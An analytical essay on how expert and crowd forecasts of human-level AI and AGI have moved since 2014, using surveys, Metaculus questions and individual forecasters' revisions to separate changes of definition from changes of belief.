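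The expected wait has varied in surveys since then. The most cited authors expected HLMI in 37 years, the 2016 respondents in 45 and the 2023 respondents in 24. A forecaster who always says "20 years" gives a later date each time, so this habit can hide a belief that AI is coming sooner but cannot produce an earlier date. If some forecasters since 2014 had this habit, the recent shift to earlier dates understates how much the others changed their minds.

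A shorter wait until the predicted date is weak evidence of a changed belief. If someone predicts 2040 in both 2013 and 2023, the wait falls from 27 years to 17 even though the predicted date hasn't changed.

A coherent forecaster shouldn't keep the median at exactly 2040 either. The typical respondent to Müller and Bostrom gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2022. Once 2022 had passed without it, the remaining 90% had to be rescaled to 100%. The new median is the year by which they originally gave HLMI a 55% chance (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). If the probability is spread evenly between their 50% year, 2040, and their 90% year, 2075, the new median is about 2044.

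So a forecaster who had seen no other evidence would have moved their forecast four years later. The matching 2023 median of 2043 is one year earlier than 2044, for a stricter target. This tips the comparison with all 170 respondents very slightly towards an earlier belief, but the difference is far too small to rely on.

### When answers are incoherent

The bound assumes that people's answers obey the rules of probability, and some do not. In the 2023 survey, 196 of the 2,778 respondents gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, such as a lower chance of a milestone within 20 years than within ten. Seven of them also gave probabilities for the fixed years that added up to 100%, perhaps because they took the three dates as alternatives. Grace and colleagues removed these answers before calculating the dates.

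They could not remove incoherence between groups, such as the 69-year gap between the date one randomly chosen group gave for all tasks and the date another gave for all occupations. Adamczewski says that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say that experts disagree. If opinion is unstable in that sense, M(t, d) has no single value to compare.

Careless reading does not always undermine the conclusion. If respondents ignore the definition and answer about a vague idea of human-level AI, the definition part of the shift is zero and the whole observed difference is a change of belief. For the most cited authors and the 2023 survey, that change would be seven years on the matching method, exactly the minimum that the bound gives.

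The conclusion fails if the stricter wording makes people give *earlier* dates, which it may have done here. Müller and Bostrom's question was about professions, and the 2023 question was about tasks. Within the 2023 survey, the wording about tasks produced much earlier dates than the wording about occupations. If "profession" makes people think of surgeons and "task" makes them think of folding laundry, the change of wording alone could have moved the date seven years earlier.

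The survey's question about occupations is closer to Müller and Bostrom's in this respect. It too is stricter than their definition, since it covers all occupations and requires machines to be both better and cheaper. Its date was 2116, later than the most cited authors' 2050, but the stricter definition could explain the gap, so this comparison is not evidence of a changed belief.

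## Forecasts repeated in the same words

Several groups have asked the same forecasting question more than once. The forecast date can still change if new people respond or if people interpret the same words differently.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey of researchers lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions in the 2023 round matched those in the two earlier rounds, and the definitions of HLMI and FAOL did not change.

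| Round | Respondents | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

Not everyone answered every question. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 for FAOL.

The forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, while the definition of HLMI stayed the same. The date moved one year earlier over the first six years, then 13 years earlier in the 14 months between the last two surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

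Question format doesn't explain the drop. Grace and colleagues point out that even the half of the 2023 sample given the format that produces later dates put HLMI 34 years away, sooner than the 2022 estimate of 37 years for both formats combined.

The FAOL date has been much less steady, moving 26 years later and then 48 years earlier. This may be because researchers disagree so widely. In Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers, many think full automation is almost certain by 2080 or 2100 and many others give it almost no chance, so the average of their curves is very flat. By his calculation, it reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% only in 2843. On a curve like that, a difference of a few percentage points in average opinion can move the 50% year by a decade or more. The latest drop was statistically significant among respondents who named years, but its size in years is a poor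 measure of how far people changed their minds.

The 10% year for HLMI moved from 2025 to 2027, but the new date is also a sign that researchers expected faster progress. Respondents in 2016 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, and respondents in 2023 gave it the same chance within four. If the 2016 group had learned nothing by 2023 except that HLMI had not arrived, and had spread their probability evenly between their published points, they would have had to move their 10% year to about 2031 rather than 2027.

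The surveys also repeated questions about 32 narrower tasks, with minor edits between 2016 and 2022. From 2022 to 2023, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but researchers expected most of the tasks within about a decade, so those dates had less room to move. The expected wait for HLMI fell by a little over a third, from 38 years to 24. If the wait for a task eight years away had fallen by the same share, its date would have moved about 1.8 years earlier, after allowing for the fourteen months between the surveys, which is somewhat more than the tasks' average shift.

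The fourth round, from December 2024, appears in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its full title ends with "sooner than we thought", which suggests that dates moved earlier again, though the date for at least one milestone moved later. In 2023 the combined forecast for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 2050. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median in the new round was about 2054.

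### The same people asked twice

AI Impacts recruits respondents anew for each survey. For the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*, researchers recontacted the 352 people who had answered in 2016 and could match 49 of them across the two surveys. These 49 were given the same definition of HLMI in the same format both times. The year by which their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, so the expected wait grew from 46 years to 57.

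The sample is so small that the change is not statistically significant and may be noise. Still, this is the closest thing to a controlled comparison from before 2020, and it provides no evidence that researchers were already predicting earlier dates for HLMI.

The same survey's questions about narrower milestones point the other way. In 2016 a milestone counted as soon as one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. In 2019 it counted only once someone had reached it and made the result public, which is a stricter condition. New respondents nevertheless gave earlier dates for 13 of the 18 milestones. A stricter condition would by itself make the dates later, so the earlier dates imply that beliefs had changed, as *Forecasting AI Progress* concludes. The date for an AI-written New York Times bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for a good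 performance in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved 29 years earlier. Each milestone had only about 37 forecasts, so the individual dates are uncertain.

Researchers surveyed in 2019 expected AI to write novels and win mathematics competitions much sooner than those surveyed in 2016 did, but their dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were about the same. Within the 2019 sample, people's milestone dates did not correlate significantly with their HLMI dates. Forecasts of when AI will be able to do "every task" seem to depend mainly on how someone imagines the hardest tasks, so progress on easier ones may not change them.

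The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel the same question in the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026. The question was how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, which panellists can answer without a definition of AGI. The panel's median forecast for AGI itself was 2050. For the impact question, panellists assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards, a "technology of the decade", are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

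Both times, the respondents were 264 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term political forecasts). The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

These changes are modest. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. But the same people answered both times, and because the question asks about a fixed year, a habit of always placing AI a set number of years ahead can't explain the changes. The question can't provide a number of years to compare with the HLMI shift.

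### Metaculus' two questions

Metaculus opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* in January 2020 and *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* that August. Each question requires a single system to meet four conditions and to be unified enough to, for example, explain its own answers.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A text-based Turing test of the kind set for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | A two-hour Turing test with adversarial judges, who may send images and audio |
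| Exams | 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | 90% on average, and at least 75% in each subject, on a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge |
| Specialised test | 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns | 90% on interview-level programming problems, at the first attempt |
| Acting in a world | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a complicated model car from instructions |

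The question was still open in late October 2026, partly because a single system has to meet all four weak conditions. Models have reportedly met most of them separately. DeepMind's program Agent57 beat the human benchmark on Atari games in March 2020, but it only plays games, and it needed far more practice than the question allows. Language models can sit exams, and some have passed for human in published trials, but few laboratories have much reason to make one learn a 1980s game under these limits.

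The title also requires someone to have tested the system and publicly announced it, so untested abilities don't count. An outsider can hardly confirm that a model met the SAT condition of seeing fewer than ten SAT papers, because companies train language models on so much of the web.

The general question has had the same name for six years, but Metaculus must have revised its list of tests at least once, because researchers published the programming test in 2021, after the question opened. Early forecasters may therefore have answered a slightly different question from later ones.

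| Question | Date of forecast | Median | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 28 January 2025 | December 2026 | 22.5 months |
| Weakly general AI | 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | 23.5 months |
| Weakly general AI | 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 months |
| General AI | 2020 | About 2070 | 50 years |
| General AI | 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | 6.9 years |
| General AI | 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 years |
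| General AI | 26 October 2026 | November 2030 | 4 years |

The 2020 figure comes from Sarma and colleagues, who also put the median at about 2033 in early 2026.

Both medians moved later during 2025. For the weak question, by Anthony (2020), this was mostly due to the passing of time, because the median moved ten months in nine months. In January 2025 the crowd gave the event a 25% chance of happening by 10 September of that year. Once that date passed without the event, and with no other news, the median should have moved to the date by which the January forecast gave a 62.5% chance (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), between late 2027 and spring 2028. The crowd's median in October 2025 was no later than that, so the shift probably doesn't reflect a loss of confidence in AI progress.

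The forecast on the general question did lengthen for some reason other than time passing. In August 2025 forecasters put very little probability on the next three months, so the passing of those months should hardly have affected the median date, but it moved later by 11 months. Over the following year it moved earlier by 31 months.

In the same year, the weak median moved only six weeks earlier, even though the weak question's conditions are easier. The median probably no longer measures what people think AI can do. On 26 October 2026, the forecast's 25% point was 23 September 2026, a month in the past. Some forecasters may have expected Metaculus to rule that an existing system had already qualified, and others may not have updated their forecasts. Either way, the September 2027 median is partly a forecast of when somebody will run the remaining tests and settle the question.

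### Forecasts that need no definition of AGI

People can check forecasts of a benchmark score or a company's revenue within a year or two, without agreeing on what intelligence is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scored the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. They had answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, according to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025).

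| Measure | When people answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55–72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2–24% | 40% | 40.7% |
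| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two starting scores are ranges because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open.

Most of these forecasters already expected rapid progress, and their benchmark forecasts were roughly right, but their revenue forecasts were far too low. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an out-of-date starting figure. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew 4.8-fold in a year.

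Good benchmark forecasts don't settle who is right about HLMI because, as Epoch AI notes, people can expect the same scores and still disagree by decades. Some of them think benchmarks reveal little about the work that remains. Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, also describe the survey's definition of HLMI differently. Epoch AI gives the AI Impacts definition, which seems to include robotics, whereas the AI Futures Project limits HLMI to cognitive tasks. The group's 2030 median is therefore hard to compare with the researchers' 2047, even though both use the same acronym.

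The way a quantity is measured can also change. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period. The 24% starting score for o3 on FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own testing, while Epoch AI's highest result for o3 was 18.7%. Forecasters were also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April, so the question was never resolved. These problems are smaller than deciding what "every task" means, and each is documented.

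Todd looked at forecasts over a longer period and found larger errors. In August 2025 Todd, a LEAP panellist, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. They passed $100 billion in July.

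The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem, 28 years before the median date in the December 2024 survey. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027. Sarma and colleagues report that LEAP's experts were still deeply divided in 2025, when a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving such a problem by 2040 and another quarter gave it only 30%.

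Not every forecast was too slow. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by a group that expected very fast progress, described month by month what AI would do. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may also prove too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

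Older forecasts show less bias. Taken together, the 2016 respondents' dates implied that AI would reach about four of their milestones by January 2022. It reached two, and *Forecasting AI Progress* found that chance could explain the difference. One of the two was the Atari benchmark, which the respondents had not expected until 2033.

So underestimating AI seems to be mainly a mistake of the last few years, and forecasters could see themselves making it. A researcher whose forecasts for benchmarks, mathematics and revenue all turned out too slow has good reason to predict AGI sooner, without changing the meaning of AGI. How much sooner is less clear, because the measures that moved fastest cover only part of AGI under any definition.

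### Earlier under every definition, by different amounts

Sarma and colleagues compared definitions directly and found that forecast dates had moved earlier for HLMI, FAOL, transformative AI and the Metaculus questions, but by very different amounts. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. They consider the direction of the change robust, but the precise dates highly sensitive to definitions and methods.

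The two shifts are much closer in size when measured as shares of the expected wait. In 2022 researchers put HLMI 38 years away and FAOL 142 years away. In 2023 the figures were 24 and 93 years, so the wait had fallen by 37% for HLMI and 35% for FAOL. On this measure, the 48-year shift for FAOL looks much larger only because FAOL was so far away to begin with.

The HLMI and FAOL forecasts changed less consistently over a longer period. From 2016 to 2023, the forecast wait fell by 47% for HLMI and by 24% for FAOL, because the FAOL date had moved later in between. The 49 matched researchers also moved their HLMI dates later between 2016 and 2019. Dates have moved earlier under every definition since 2022, but this pattern is much less clear in the years before.

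HLMI and FAOL come from the same survey in the same month, so anything that affected the whole sample, such as the publicity around ChatGPT, would have moved both. They are therefore not independent confirmations. Metaculus is a better check, because it draws on different people and uses different criteria. Its median forecast of the wait for general AI fell from about 50 years in 2020 to four in October 2026. If the forecast date had stayed at 2070, the wait would still have been 44 years, so the passing of time explains little of the drop. Even if the early criteria differed a little, this revision is far larger than the one made by the surveyed researchers.

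### Whether the same words still mean the same thing

New respondents could in principle have produced the 13-year drop in the HLMI date, since AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six publication venues in 2023. Grace and colleagues found no notable effect from the wider pool. Even a large rise in the share of respondents who studied in Asia would account for only about three of the 13 years. Still, nobody asked the same researchers the HLMI question before and after the release of ChatGPT, so the evidence is limited. The two matched panels cover 2016 to 2019 and 2025 to 2026, and the largest shift falls between them.

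The number of people forecasting general AI on Metaculus grew by less than a tenth between August 2025 and October 2026, from 1,741 to about 1,900. Newcomers could have had a disproportionate influence because the site gives recent forecasts more weight, but such a small group is unlikely to explain most of the 20 months by which the median moved earlier. The crowd has changed far more since 2020, so new forecasters are a more plausible explanation for the shift over that whole period.

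Readers may also have reinterpreted the definition. Someone who read "every task" in 2016 may have pictured robots, surgeons and scientists, while someone who had just spent a year using ChatGPT may have pictured essays and computer code. The forecast date would then move earlier even though nobody had changed their view of when AI could do any particular task.

The surveys allow an indirect test of this because they also ask how likely AI is to become vastly better than humans within a given time *after* HLMI. If people had started to picture an easier HLMI, they should have expected a longer gap between the two, and these probabilities should have fallen. In both 2022 and 2023, the medians were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. The test is not conclusive, because people who had also come to expect faster progress would have raised their answers, which might have cancelled out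 a fall.

Questions about concrete tasks are harder to reinterpret, since "fold laundry" means much the same before and after ChatGPT. The forecast dates for most of the 32 tasks also moved earlier, though by a somewhat smaller proportion than the HLMI date. Changed beliefs therefore explain at least part of the HLMI shift, and reinterpretation could explain some of the rest.

The criteria behind the Metaculus questions are also narrower than their headlines. An AI that could chat for two hours, pass exams, write code and build a model car might still be unable to do most jobs. This helps explain why Metaculus forecasts give earlier dates than surveys of researchers. It doesn't explain why the median Metaculus date has moved earlier, because the criteria were narrow from the start.

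Narrow criteria could still exaggerate the fall if AI improves faster on things that people can test than on everything else. Benchmark scores have risen sharply while GDP and employment have barely responded, which gives this some support. Revenue is evidence against it, because customers pay for work they find useful, and revenue has also exceeded forecasts. The weak question has had the opposite problem, staying open because it requires tests that few people want to run.

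## Forecasters who changed their date, their definition or both

A survey's forecast date may move partly because new people responded. One person's forecasts over several years avoid that problem, but the person may start forecasting a different event. Between any two forecasts, someone may have changed the date, the definition, both or neither. These categories describe pairs of forecasts rather than people, because someone can keep a definition one year and change it the next.

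### Neither changed

Kurzweil bet Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and in 2018 he gave Ford the same year and test. That was the earliest date in Ford's poll, but it looks fairly ordinary beside Metaculus' October 2026 median of November 2030 for a general AI system, which also has to pass a Turing test.

### The same year, from "roughly human level" to "minimal AGI"

Legg has named 2028 since 2009, first as the mean of a forecast and later as the median. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) recalled having predicted for ten years "roughly human level AGI in the year 2025". A more careful estimate in the same post gave 2025 as the most likely year, 2028 as the mean and a 90% range of 2018 to 2036. In a 2011 interview, according to TIME, Legg gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2028. The difference is small, since the median of the 2009 forecast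 lies between the most likely year and the mean, at about 2027.

In 2023 Legg discussed the forecast with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and said that progress is hard to measure because AGI is about generality rather than any specific task (transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*). By December 2025 Legg was dividing AGI into minimal and full AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Legg's 50% chance by 2028 is for minimal AGI, which can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Legg expects full AGI, which covers the whole range of human cognition, including new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI.

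Whether the definition changed depends on what "roughly human level" meant in 2009. Legg didn't specify which people or tasks counted, but predicted that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it. That suggests a threshold people could dispute, which fits minimal AGI better than a machine that devises scientific theories. If so, Legg has only made the definition more precise. If the old target was closer to full AGI, the date has moved from 2028 to between 2031 and 2034.

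An unchanged year can also hide a changed belief. Legg's 2011 forecast gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. If the probability was spread evenly between those years, the forecast implied about a 42% chance of arrival by the end of 2025. Someone who had learned nothing since 2011 except that human-level AI had not arrived would now put the median where the old forecast reached 71% (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5), in 2039 or 2040. The same method gives about 2031 for the narrower 2009 forecast. If Legg was forecasting minimal AGI all along, staying at 2028 means that he came to expect it sooner than his earlier forecasts now imply, by about three years for the 2009 forecast and more than ten for the 2011 one. If he was originally forecasting full AGI, even the direction of the change depends on which forecast is used.

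### Both changed

Cotra's 2020 forecast was for transformative AI, defined by how much it would speed up economic growth. In 2021, an interviewer on the AXRP podcast suggested that this definition left open what the program would actually do. Cotra saw that as an advantage when describing what mattered, but pictured something more specific when thinking about strategy. This was a single deep-learning model, or a group of similar ones, that could automate enough tasks to speed up growth that much.

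In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2050, forecast in 2020, to about 2040. One of the main reasons was a lower bar for what counts as transformative. Others included surprisingly fast progress and the possibility of training systems on tasks that give quick feedback. The ten-year shift therefore reflects both a changed definition and changed beliefs about when AI will arrive. A higher bar cannot be met before a lower one, so Cotra's 2022 median for the original bar must have been 2040 or later. The change in beliefs accounts for at most ten years of the shift, and possibly much less.

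In the November 2023 discussion *AI Timelines*, three forecasters estimated when AI would be able to automate 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. The median was four years away for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI. Cotra's answer corresponds to about 2036, which is earlier than her 2040 date for an industrial revolution. The two targets are different and neither is stricter, so the change in date doesn't show that she had changed her mind again.

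Erdil's case is clearer, even though the definition changed. Erdil's 2023 answer for automating 99% of remote jobs corresponds to about 2063. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil's median for "full automation" is 2040. Full automation of work, or even of remote work alone, is stricter than the 2023 target, so Erdil's date for that target has moved at least 23 years earlier. This conclusion would fail only if "full automation" referred to something narrower, such as AI research.

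Kokotajlo has forecast dates for several milestones. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* combines these forecasts into a single series of AGI medians going back to 2018 and quotes many of the original statements.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | The event in the original statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Parity between human and machine intelligence |
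| Early 2020 | About 2050 | HLMI |
| November 2020 | 2030 | The "point of no return" |
| November 2023 | 2027 | 99% of fully remote jobs automatable |
| April 2025 | 2028 | The intelligence explosion |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | TED-AI |

Lifland, who compiled the series, inferred the first two medians from probabilities for 2040, so they are very rough. The fastest drop, 20 years within 2020, coincides with a change of target from HLMI to the point of no return. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. AI might reach that point well before it can do every job, so part of the drop may come from the new target.

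However, forecasters do not always interpret a question exactly as it is worded. The 2018 Metaculus question that Kokotajlo answered has conditions that might be easier to meet than those for TED-AI, but according to the AI Futures Project, he read it at the time as something like TED-AI. If that recollection is right, the first and last forecasts in the series are closer to predicting the same thing than the published wording suggests.

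### A new date for the same event

From 2025 the AI Futures Project defined its milestones in writing and kept those definitions, which makes later changes to its forecasts easier to interpret. Newspapers still misreported them. In January 2026 some wrote that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for dangerous AI, but they were comparing the scenario's 2027, the year its authors thought most likely, with a later median. Some also mistook the default forecast on the project's website, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and it moved later during 2025, but by less than those reports suggested.

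Within months, the forecasts moved earlier instead. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses as its main milestone an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Between January and April, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their dates for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, putting Kokotajlo's at roughly mid-2029.

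One of their reasons was a lower estimate of what an Automated Coder would require, which can look like a change of definition. They forecast the Automated Coder partly from time horizons, which the evaluation organisation METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes at a given success rate. Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years. Kokotajlo lowered this to one year, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as evidence. The forecast event was still the one about laying off engineers.

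That estimate accounts for part of the shift. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings. Kokotajlo expected a doubling every four months, so removing those doublings brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total change. This assumes steady growth, and the contribution would be smaller if doublings sped up. Most of the rest presumably came from shortening the doubling time, which Kokotajlo had previously put at 5.5 months.

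In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) kept the same milestone and reported slightly earlier dates. They also began to forecast the milestone from company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need.

By November the headline milestone was the superhuman AI researcher, so comparing headlines would again mix two events. But Kokotajlo had also forecast this milestone in August, and his median date was just before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all think it will probably arrive during 2027. They also give TED-AI a 35–65% chance before 2028, depending on the forecaster. The biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The forecasters calculated that AI alone had multiplied the pace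 by 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

Patel (2026) changed dates in the same month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel recalls thinking earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away, and now expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. Patel describes the new target as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. This is looser than Bostrom's definition, which requires superintelligence to greatly exceed people. Patel uses the word "superintelligence" for both forecasts, so this looks like a changed belief, but Patel recalls the earlier forecast without defining the term.

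### People Ford interviewed

Two of the best-known people in *Architects of Intelligence* are hard to place in any of the four groups. One is Nick Bostrom. When asked in Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* how long it would be until a machine became superintelligent, he answered "Nobody knows" and instead gave the survey's mid-century median for human-level AI. There is therefore no earlier Bostrom date for superintelligence to compare with a later one.

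In 2018, Hinton gave Ford a range of 10 to 100 years for AI to pass a two-hour Turing test. A later forecast by Hinton of AI that surpasses people would be for a much harder target. If he expected it within 20 years of 2023, for example, the forecast would still overlap with the 2018 range, so the dates alone could not show how far his expectations had changed.

### FutureSearch's comparison

*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, published in 2026 by FutureSearch, which sells AI research and forecasting tools, charts the forecasts of many of these people together. It follows 13 individuals, Metaculus and FutureSearch itself from about 2023 to April 2026. The common definition is "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". FutureSearch admits that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the researchers, but includes everyone it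 judged close enough to be informative.

A poorly fitting definition distorts a comparison differently depending on whether it stays the same. Metaculus has always required a system to assemble a model car, which isn't cognitive labour. The Metaculus line may therefore be too high or too low on the chart but still correctly show which way the crowd moved. Kokotajlo's forecast published in 2023 was for 99% of remote jobs, and the one published in 2026 was for TED-AI. A single line joining them includes any effect of changing the definition, and a reader can't see where the change happened.

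In choosing people for the chart, FutureSearch also favors those who publish precise dates and revise them, because it thinks they have the best track records. Bengio and Hassabis are on the chart and both spoke to Ford, but Ford's poll didn't give a year for either name, so their lines can't be extended back to 2018.

Most forecasters on the chart moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, though Tamay Besiroglu was among the exceptions. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Metaculus, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved their dates later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

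In 2025, many forecasters moved their dates later and then reversed within months. Metaculus followed the same pattern with fixed criteria. A gradual slide towards easier definitions wouldn't easily explain these reversals, because it would keep making dates earlier. They are therefore good evidence that these forecasters were responding to events, at least since 2025. The chart is less informative about the longer move from 2023 to 2025, when dates got earlier, as they also would if definitions were getting easier.

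The agreement is weaker evidence about AI itself, because the forecasters influence one another. The fifteen lines on the chart turn together, but they could reflect a handful of independent judgements. Kokotajlo moved to 2028 after hearing an argument from Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, and to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt. All four forecasters are on the chart. In 2024, Lifland moved from 2038 to 2035, and attributes the change at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines.

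FutureSearch also observes that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will update. Someone who expects to be more confident next month in AGI by 2030 already has a reason to be more confident today. This rule applies to the probability of AGI by a given year, but a median date should move gradually later as time passes without AGI. That effect may explain a little of the movement in 2025. It can't explain much of Kokotajlo's shift of more than two years unless he had thought AGI quite likely to arrive in 2025.

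### What a stated reason adds

When forecasters explain a new date by citing evidence about the speed of AI progress, that is a reason to think their beliefs changed, since they wouldn't need such evidence to adopt a different definition. Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021, for transformative AI, to about 2050 in July 2022. Lifland attributed the change to having "badly underestimated progress" on MATH and MMLU, tests of mathematics and general knowledge. This explanation suggests that the belief probably changed, even if the target turns out to have shifted slightly too.

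The best reasons concern a measurement that someone had already predicted. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In February, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. By 5 March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) had raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours. It gave no new date for AGI, but the revision is firmer evidence of a changed belief than the ten-year shift of 2022, because both the original and revised forecasts were of the same quantity.

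Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, did something similar with evidence for slower progress. He had seen good arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, perhaps with models completing eight-hour tasks by August. Instead, time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 historically, which was about 50% faster but well short of the jump he had thought possible. Reaching eight hours would have supported an earlier date, so the test could have come out either way.

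The reasons forecasters give can also show that part of a change has little to do with AI progress. Without Cotra's 2022 explanation, readers could not have known that a lower bar had contributed to the earlier date. Lifland's remark about the people he spent time with in 2024 is evidence that his belief changed, but hardly evidence of new information about AI.

Patel changed the date because of what AI might do to AI research. The essay cites AI's rapid progress in mathematics and argues that AI research likewise rewards solving many well-defined problems. But Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still maintains that current models lack basic learning abilities and that it is wrong to expect them to automate all white-collar work. Someone who saw only "superintelligence by 2030" could easily conclude that Patel had also come to think today's models were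 close to doing ordinary office jobs.

People can be mistaken about why they changed their minds, or wait for a respectable occasion to announce the change. Mowshowitz thinks many of the November 2026 revisions were overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving, and asks why people needed METR to confirm it. If that is right, the METR report marks when these forecasters announced a new belief, but much of the evidence for it was already months old.

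## Which older criteria current models meet

Some of the events that people forecast between 2014 and 2020 may already have happened. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia both said they thought AGI had arrived, without saying which definition they meant. Whether current models meet the older definitions depends heavily on the wording. They pass a short Turing test, but they are a long way from doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Several other criteria are still untested.

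### Conversation

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. The conversations lasted up to five minutes, the length Turing suggested. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. They would have picked it about half the time if they had been guessing, so the model seemed more human than the people it was compared with.

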